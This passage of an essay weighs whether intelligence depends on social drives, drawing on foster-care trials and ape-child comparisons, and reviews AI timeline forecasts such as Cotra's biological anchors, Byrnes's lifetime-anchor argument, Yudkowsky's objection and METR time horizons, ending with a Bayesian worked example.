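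Byrnes mentions in a comment that he has known only two high-functioning sociopaths, so the sample is small. He also thinks they have some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys. That interest may be what a child needs in order to learn from adults. The argument therefore works well against the idea that intelligence requires guilt or sympathy, but it gives little reason to doubt that intelligence requires an interest in people.

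It is also unclear whether callous people were born without the usual drives. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reviews a trial in Romania that moved some children from institutions to foster families. At age 12, the children not assigned to foster care were 7.2 times more likely to score above a cut-off for callous and unemotional traits. The groups' scores on the full scale didn't differ significantly, so this result is shaky. But if care in early childhood affects callousness, some callous adults may have started life with ordinary social drives and used them to learn.

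Another reply is that every sociopath grew up among people who weren't sociopaths. Those people talked to them as babies and wrote their schoolbooks, perhaps because they enjoyed explaining things or wanted admiration. A whole species of sociopaths might never have developed mathematics. This is a fair point about how human intelligence evolved, but it matters less for AI, because a machine built today could, like a sociopath, learn from a culture that other people's drives have already produced.

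### Children without families

The Romanian trial, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, is the best experiment on how much a child's intelligence depends on other people. It began with 136 young children living in institutions, where each caregiver looked after many children on a fixed routine. When the children were 22 months old on average, the researchers randomly assigned half of them to foster families that the project had recruited, trained and paid. The rest received the care they would have had anyway.

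Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested those they could still reach at 18:

| Group | People tested | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to foster care | 49 | 73.5 |
| Assigned to usual care | 46 | 64.7 |
| Never in an institution | 40 | 94.8 |

After adjustment, the difference between the first two groups was 9 points. Children were assigned to these two groups at random, so foster care very likely caused the difference. Most of the comparison group had also left the institutions by the age of four and a half, so the trial probably underestimates the benefit of living in a family. The gap of more than 20 points between these children and those who had never been in an institution is harder to interpret, because the two populations may have differed before birth.

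The foster children gained most in verbal comprehension, about 11 points. Their advantages in working memory and in reasoning about shapes were smaller and could be due to chance. Children who moved earlier also tended to score higher, by about 0.8 points for each month, but the age at which they moved was not randomly assigned.

The researchers then asked why foster care helped. The quality of caregiving they had observed in early childhood accounted statistically for 49 per cent of the effect, and the security of the child's attachment to a caregiver for 71 per cent. These two factors overlap, so the percentages shouldn't be added together. Height, weight, head size and motor development did not explain the effect. Humphreys and colleagues suggest that the emotional side of the relationship may matter most, such as whether a child can use an adult as a safe base for exploring. But the trial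 didn't assign attachment security at random, and better food or schools may have contributed.

The project shows that children with ordinary human learning ability and drives learn much less in a place where few adults respond to them. People sometimes cite it as proof that intelligence needs social drives, but it doesn't show this, because the children in both groups presumably had the same drives on average and only their surroundings differed. The attachment result fits the idea that a child learns more when somebody satisfies its wish for closeness, but it fits almost as well with the simpler idea that affectionate foster parents talked to the children much more.

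### Apes, toddlers and small innate differences

Comparing learners who differ in their social drives and in little else would show what those drives add. Nobody has such a pair, but chimpanzees and small children come closer than most. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a demonstration to open a tube.

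The children and the chimpanzees were both correct about two-thirds of the time on the physical tests. On the social tests, the children were correct about three-quarters of the time and the apes about a third. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that children of that age have special skills for learning from others, rather than simply being more intelligent overall. Those skills give them access to their culture's knowledge, including knowledge that later helps them do much better on the physical tests.

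The comparison wasn't entirely even. Humans tested both groups, so only the children were learning from their own species. The children had also spent two and a half years in homes full of talk and pointing, while many of the apes were orphans living in sanctuaries. A test of skill at 30 months also can't show whether the children were born with that skill or only with an interest in people that led them to acquire it.

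Heyes prefers the second possibility. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), she argues that the innate differences between human and chimpanzee minds are mostly small adjustments. Human babies are more tolerant of company and find it more rewarding, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful general abilities to learn, remember and control themselves. She attributes the remaining differences to culture. In her view, children learn even imitation and the ability to understand other minds from the people around them, much as they learn to read.

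Reading is her best analogy, because it is too recent to have evolved, yet literate adults have a region of cortex that specialises in it. Some research on newborns also supports her. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found that they were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing an adult do it than after seeing something else. Psychologists had long believed that babies imitate facial expressions from birth, which would be hard to explain without an innate mechanism. Other researchers dispute her account of how children come to understand minds and language, and it does not easily explain babies' early success at some tests of both.

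If Heyes is right, a learner needs only a few social drives to benefit from a culture, and guilt, pride and sympathy are not among them. That would fit the learner-plus-drives view very well. But she also lists stronger general learning as a requirement. Drives lead a learner to the right material, but it must also be able to use that material, so a chimpanzee with a human baby's interest in faces would presumably still not learn to read.

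How much a machine needs even this short list depends on how it gets access to human culture. A language model's developers choose its training text, so it can learn from trillions of words people wrote without having an interest in people. A robot that had to learn from its own cameras and microphones would have to choose what to look at and listen to. Without a drive towards faces and speech, it might spend its early training on things that teach it little about the culture, such as passing traffic.

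## What each view implies for forecasts, and what evidence would settle it

A programmer could probably give a robot a crude interest in faces within a week, but nobody has mapped every synapse in even a mouse's brain. The date people forecast for human-level AI therefore depends on which tasks they think must be done first.

### How each view turns into a date

On the full-detail view, human-level AI won't arrive until researchers can scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model. The cost of scanning has been falling, and forecasters can extrapolate that trend, but progress in modelling is much harder to forecast. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for decades and still can't fully emulate its nervous system. This view therefore implies a date for human-level AI that is an unknown number of years after the first human connectome.

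On the learner-plus-drives view, human-level AI will arrive after someone finds the right learning algorithm and then engineers and trains it. Forecasts based on this view have wide ranges because there is no trend to extrapolate to predict when someone will find the algorithm.

The hard-drives view implies different dates depending on what the drives are for. If a machine needs rich drives to become intelligent, human-level AI won't arrive until researchers have mapped the brain's reward functions or invented substitutes. If it needs them only to have decent values, human-level AI could arrive as early as under the learner-plus-drives view, but with motives nobody wanted.

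The human-data view is the easiest to extrapolate, because there are figures for computing, data and test results. METR's latest time horizon is about a working week, and the horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach a working month (170 hours) in seven or eight months and half a working year (1,000 hours) in about 17. Those lengths matter because, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the forecasters at AI Futures think AI will start seriously improving itself at a horizon between a few weeks and a few months, though that range may correspond to a very different number on METR's scale.

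Both dates would be about a year and a half later if Naam's 33- to 41-fold gap between benchmarks and real company work stayed the same. The trend is also a poor guide to jobs whose answers a computer can't check.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive (Alexander, *Biological Anchors*, 2022). Her forecast is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the most detailed attempt to derive a date from facts about the brain. She estimated when a "transformative" model would arrive, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution if people ran many copies of it. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her numbers as "very much in flux".

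She first estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods. Then she estimated how fast better algorithms would reduce that number, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. The forecast date is the first year when developers can afford the training.

The brain comes in at the start, because nobody knew how much training a transformative model needed. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, or anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) summarises them:

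| Anchor | What training has to match | Median number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
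| Genome | A network as powerful as the brain, with one adjustable number for each byte of the genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covered the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The horizon is the time needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The result is immediate for a network that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that learns to run a company.

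The lifetime anchor starts from an estimate that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, reasoning that human inventions are usually less efficient than nature's, and then ruled out some very low values, which raised the median further.

The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, roughly 775 million, which is far fewer than the brain has synapses. But it also assumes that training works like evolution, where an animal has to live for years to test its genome. Suppose for simplicity that training needs one such life for each adjustable number, and that a life takes 10²⁴ operations. The total is then about 8 × 10³² operations, close to Cotra's median.

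For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. Some people treat this anchor as an upper bound, since evolution did produce intelligence. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the figure leaves out the animals' environment, which could take far more computation to simulate than their nervous systems.

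Together the anchors gave a 47 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft, mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. Averaging is a problem because the anchors make different assumptions about what training requires. If training has to repeat evolution, the lifetime figure is irrelevant, and an average of the two figures doesn't estimate the training needed in either case.

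The anchors also don't cover all four views. The lifetime anchor is closest to the learner-plus-drives view, and the neural network anchors are closest to the human-data view. None of them includes the time people would need to work out a reward function, so the forecast could be right about computing and still be far too early if the drives are the hard part.

### Byrnes on the genome and the lifetime

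Byrnes thinks the genome anchor compares the genome with the wrong part of an AI system. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he separates an inner algorithm, such as a program that plays Pac-Man, from the outer algorithm that improves it. In the brain's case, the inner algorithm is whatever the brain runs, and the outer one is evolution. The genome anchor assumes that developers will also use an outer algorithm to search for the brain's learning algorithm. Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, so in his analogy the genome corresponds to source code and a child's learning to training. The genome's length may then roughly indicate the program's length, but it is unrelated to the number of parameters that must be trained.

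This objection is convincing if people can work out the algorithm. Otherwise, they might have to search for it automatically, and something like the genome anchor would become relevant again.

He takes the lifetime anchor much more seriously. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), he assumes for the sake of argument that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that people could understand, that this algorithm is very different from deep neural networks, and that someone will eventually find it. He says he doesn't exactly believe all this, but if it is true, the amount of computation a brain does while growing up is a natural estimate of how much training would need.

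Cotra gave this anchor a weight of only 5 per cent, partly because it implied that companies could already have afforded to train a transformative model. Running 10²⁴ operations would have cost about $10 million in 2019, and DeepMind had already used a tenth as much computation on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Byrnes replies that companies can't run an algorithm nobody has found. Cotra also pointed out that neural networks need far more data than a child gets, and Byrnes replies that a different algorithm might not need as much.

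He also rejects her factor of 1,000 for human inefficiency, because he thinks the estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second already includes it. On his figures, a computer doing that many operations would use about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain. Multiplying by another 1,000 would give 200 megawatts and count the same inefficiency twice. He expects the true factor to be well below 1 after a few years of work on the algorithm. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the multiplication. Similarly, running the brain's algorithm directly should take much less computation than simulating the neurons that run it.

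Under these assumptions, Byrnes thought there was more than a one in four chance that training would cost under $10 million and that industrial systems would be ready within ten years of the discovery. He based the development time on deep learning, which took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, to the billion-parameter language model GPT-2. He guessed that a new algorithm would need three to six years, because it could use many of the same chips, tools and engineers.

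Training might also be slow. A computer that could only run the algorithm at the speed of a brain would need decades to train one machine to an adult's level. Byrnes thinks it could go much faster, because AlphaStar's training took 14 days, and at the same rate 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days. Training could be that fast only if the new algorithm can run on many chips at once and the machine can learn mostly from books, videos and virtual worlds. If it had to spend years handling real objects and talking to people, faster chips wouldn't help much.

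The argument makes it plausible that human-level AI would come soon after the discovery, but it gives no reason to expect the discovery in any particular year.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky rejected the whole method, arguing that AI will use computation so differently from a brain that the brain's total computation is no guide to what AI needs. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes from this that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

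In his view, the date when strong AI arrives depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of computing people have is easy to graph. His cautionary example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would reach his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

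Yudkowsky also thought the date in Cotra's report was too late, because he expected researchers to find methods that needed less compute long before they had enough to run the ones she described. He thought that either deep learning would succeed sooner than she expected, or impatient people would invent something else.

The comparison with 20 watts is a good reason not to treat any anchor as a central estimate, but a weaker reason not to use anchors as rough limits. Someone who learns that the brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second rather than 10²⁵ should be somewhat more optimistic about matching it, even if a machine would use those operations differently.

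### What went wrong with the forecast

By February 2026, a median date in the 2050s looked much too late. Cotra had already moved hers to 2040 in 2022. Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had predicted spending and the price of computing fairly well, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the measured figure was 200 per cent.

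Her estimate came mostly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought progress on a broad task would be harder. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet used up the easy gains. Even the study's original rate is an efficiency gain of only 68 per cent a year, so her adjustment wasn't the main problem.

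The error matters because growth compounds. With the other factors included, Cotra expected the effective computing behind the best models to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Suppose a transformative model needed a trillion times as much as the best model of 2020. At the expected rate, models would reach that level in about 22 years, in 2042. At the measured rate, they would reach it in about 12, in 2032. Alexander reports a similar result from John Crox, who put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model and found that the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

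The anchors made surprisingly little difference to the estimates. Alexander says the estimates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. The blogger nostalgebraist had warned that such a complicated model might depend on one or two guesses, giving algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, made the related criticism that Cotra had entered single values for the important rates, which made the model overconfident.

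Alexander also gives Yudkowsky some credit. He thinks progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected and has needed no new paradigm, but that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting AI before 2050 were basically right. Nobody can confirm those reasons or the corrected date yet. The 2030 forecast agrees with what most forecasters already believe, but that agreement doesn't test it.

The same arithmetic applies to the full-detail view. Dettmers put the brain's computing at about 10²¹ operations a second, a million times Cotra's starting figure. The raw computing available for training grew about 3.6 times a year between 2020 and 2025, and at that rate it would grow a millionfold in about 11 years. So even if Dettmers was right about neurons, the need for more computing power alone wouldn't delay human-level AI by much more than a decade, if companies could keep expanding at that pace. The full-detail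 view implies long delays mostly because people would have to measure and understand the brain's biology.

### Byrnes's 5 to 25 years

In January 2026, Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AI was 5 to 25 years away, which means it would arrive between roughly 2031 and 2051. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the remaining work into three jobs. Researchers could plausibly work out the learning subsystem within a decade or two. The engineering would probably add a couple of years, less than he guessed in 2021. The steering subsystem might take almost no extra time.

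He doesn't see the steering subsystem as a major obstacle because a capable machine needs only the drives in his category A. If those are nearly all curiosity and an interest in human speech, researchers could test different versions as soon as they had a learner to attach them to. The forecast is weakest on the signals that help set up the learner itself, which could be as hard to find as the learning algorithm.

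His forecast for safe motives is much gloomier. He expects developers to ignore the drives behind sympathy and generosity until a capable machine is running, then try to work them out in whatever time is left. He accepts the hard-drives view's claim about values but not its claim about capability, so he can consider human drives extremely hard to copy and still give a date as early as 2031.

### Observations that would separate the views

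The four observations below would be more informative than another estimate of the brain's computing power. The predictions are simplified, because people who share a view disagree about details.

| Observation | Full detail | Learner plus drives | Hard drives | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mammal simulated from its connectome behaves like the living animal | Only with detailed cells | Possible with simple cells | Possible if the copy includes its drives | No prediction |
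| An agent raised from scratch on a few drives becomes broadly competent | No | Yes | No, or yes with bad values | Possible but unnecessary |
| A language-based system does open-ended work for months unaided | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, or yes with bad values | Yes |
| Researchers fully map the circuits behind one human social drive | The drive depends on cell chemistry | A short rule, or one a machine can skip | Many special cases | No prediction |

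| Observation | How strongly it would count | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated mammal | Strongly against the full-detail view if simple cells are enough, otherwise weakly | The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers about a cubic millimetre |
| Agent raised on a few drives | Very strongly if it works, weakly if it fails | Works in closed games such as chess and Go |
| Months of unaided work | Very strongly if it works, and failure counts for more as training grows | About a working week, half the time, mostly on tasks a computer can check |
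| Map of a social drive | Strongly on how hard the drive is to copy, weakly on whether a machine needs it | Byrnes has proposed circuits, but some of their key neurons are unknown |

A simulated mouse would be a great achievement in neuroscience, but it couldn't do a person's job. It would help answer this question mainly by letting researchers test which details of the brain can be left out, as they might first do with simulated worms and flies. If the mouse still learned mazes and avoided cats after simple neurons replaced the detailed ones, that would be strong evidence against the view that human-level AI requires copying the brain in full.

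Raising an agent from scratch is the cleanest test of the learner-plus-drives view, as long as its designers don't build in human knowledge. People could talk to the agent, as parents talk to a child, but it couldn't start as a network already trained on internet text. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the learning algorithm, the drives, the surroundings or the amount of computing could be at fault. Researchers would learn more by raising many agents with the same algorithm and different lists of drives. If the agents became competent only after researchers had added dozens of drives, the hard-drives view would gain a lot of support.

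A reasonable test of the human-data view is whether a system can complete a months-long project without help, even when it gets stuck. Alexander points out that most human projects take less than a year, or at least divide into parts that do. The project should require the system to decide what to do next, such as investigating why a crop is failing in one district. Experts should judge the result without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. Success would refute the claim that a machine must copy neurons to do this kind of work, but not Byrnes's belief that a far more efficient algorithm exists.

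### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody forecasting which route will reach human-level AI first gives the full-detail view 20 per cent, the learner-plus-drives view 40 per cent and the human-data view 40 per cent. The hard-drives view gets no separate probability because it involves the same two parts as the learner-plus-drives view and differs over which is harder.

A language-based system then completes a six-month project unaided. The person thinks the chance of seeing this by now was 0.1 if the full-detail view is right, 0.3 if the learner-plus-drives view is right and 0.6 if the human-data view is right. To update, they multiply each starting probability by the matching chance, then divide by the total, which is 0.38:

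| View | Before | Chance of the observation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Learner plus drives | 40% | 0.3 | 0.12 | 32% |
| Human data | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 63% |

If the deadline had passed without such a project, the same method would give 29, 45 and 26 per cent. The human-data view would go from joint most likely to least likely, so its supporters can't count a success in its favour without counting a failure against it.

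The chance for the full-detail view is as high as 0.1 because a system could finish one long project and still fall short of a capable person at other tasks. If the system could do nearly everything a person can, that chance would have to be almost zero, and so would the view's final probability.

Repeating the calculation for every similar success would overstate the evidence. Applying it twice would raise the probability of the human-data view to 79 per cent, but a second project by the same model provides largely the same evidence as the first. A success in a very different field, or by a system with very different training, would justify a larger update.

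### Evidence about brains alone

Some results could settle old arguments in neuroscience but hardly change forecasts of human-level AI. If researchers confirmed Byrnes's circuit for sympathy, they would know much more about why people care for each other, but a machine might still do a person's work without that circuit. Similarly, a machine might not need an inborn concept of objects or NMDA receptors, even if researchers proved that babies are born with the concept and that human thought depends on the receptors. Conversely, a language model that ran a company for a year could change forecasts, but it wouldn't show that children learn as language models do.

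Researchers can test whether a discovery about the brain matters for AI by building it into a machine. If they found a new learning rule in the cortex, they could train two networks on the same data with the same amount of computing, one using the new rule and the other using backpropagation. If the new rule needed a thousandth of the data to learn the same things, people who hold the learner-plus-drives view should forecast human-level AI much earlier. If it did no better than backpropagation, it could still be exactly how people learn, but there would be little reason for forecasts to depend on it.
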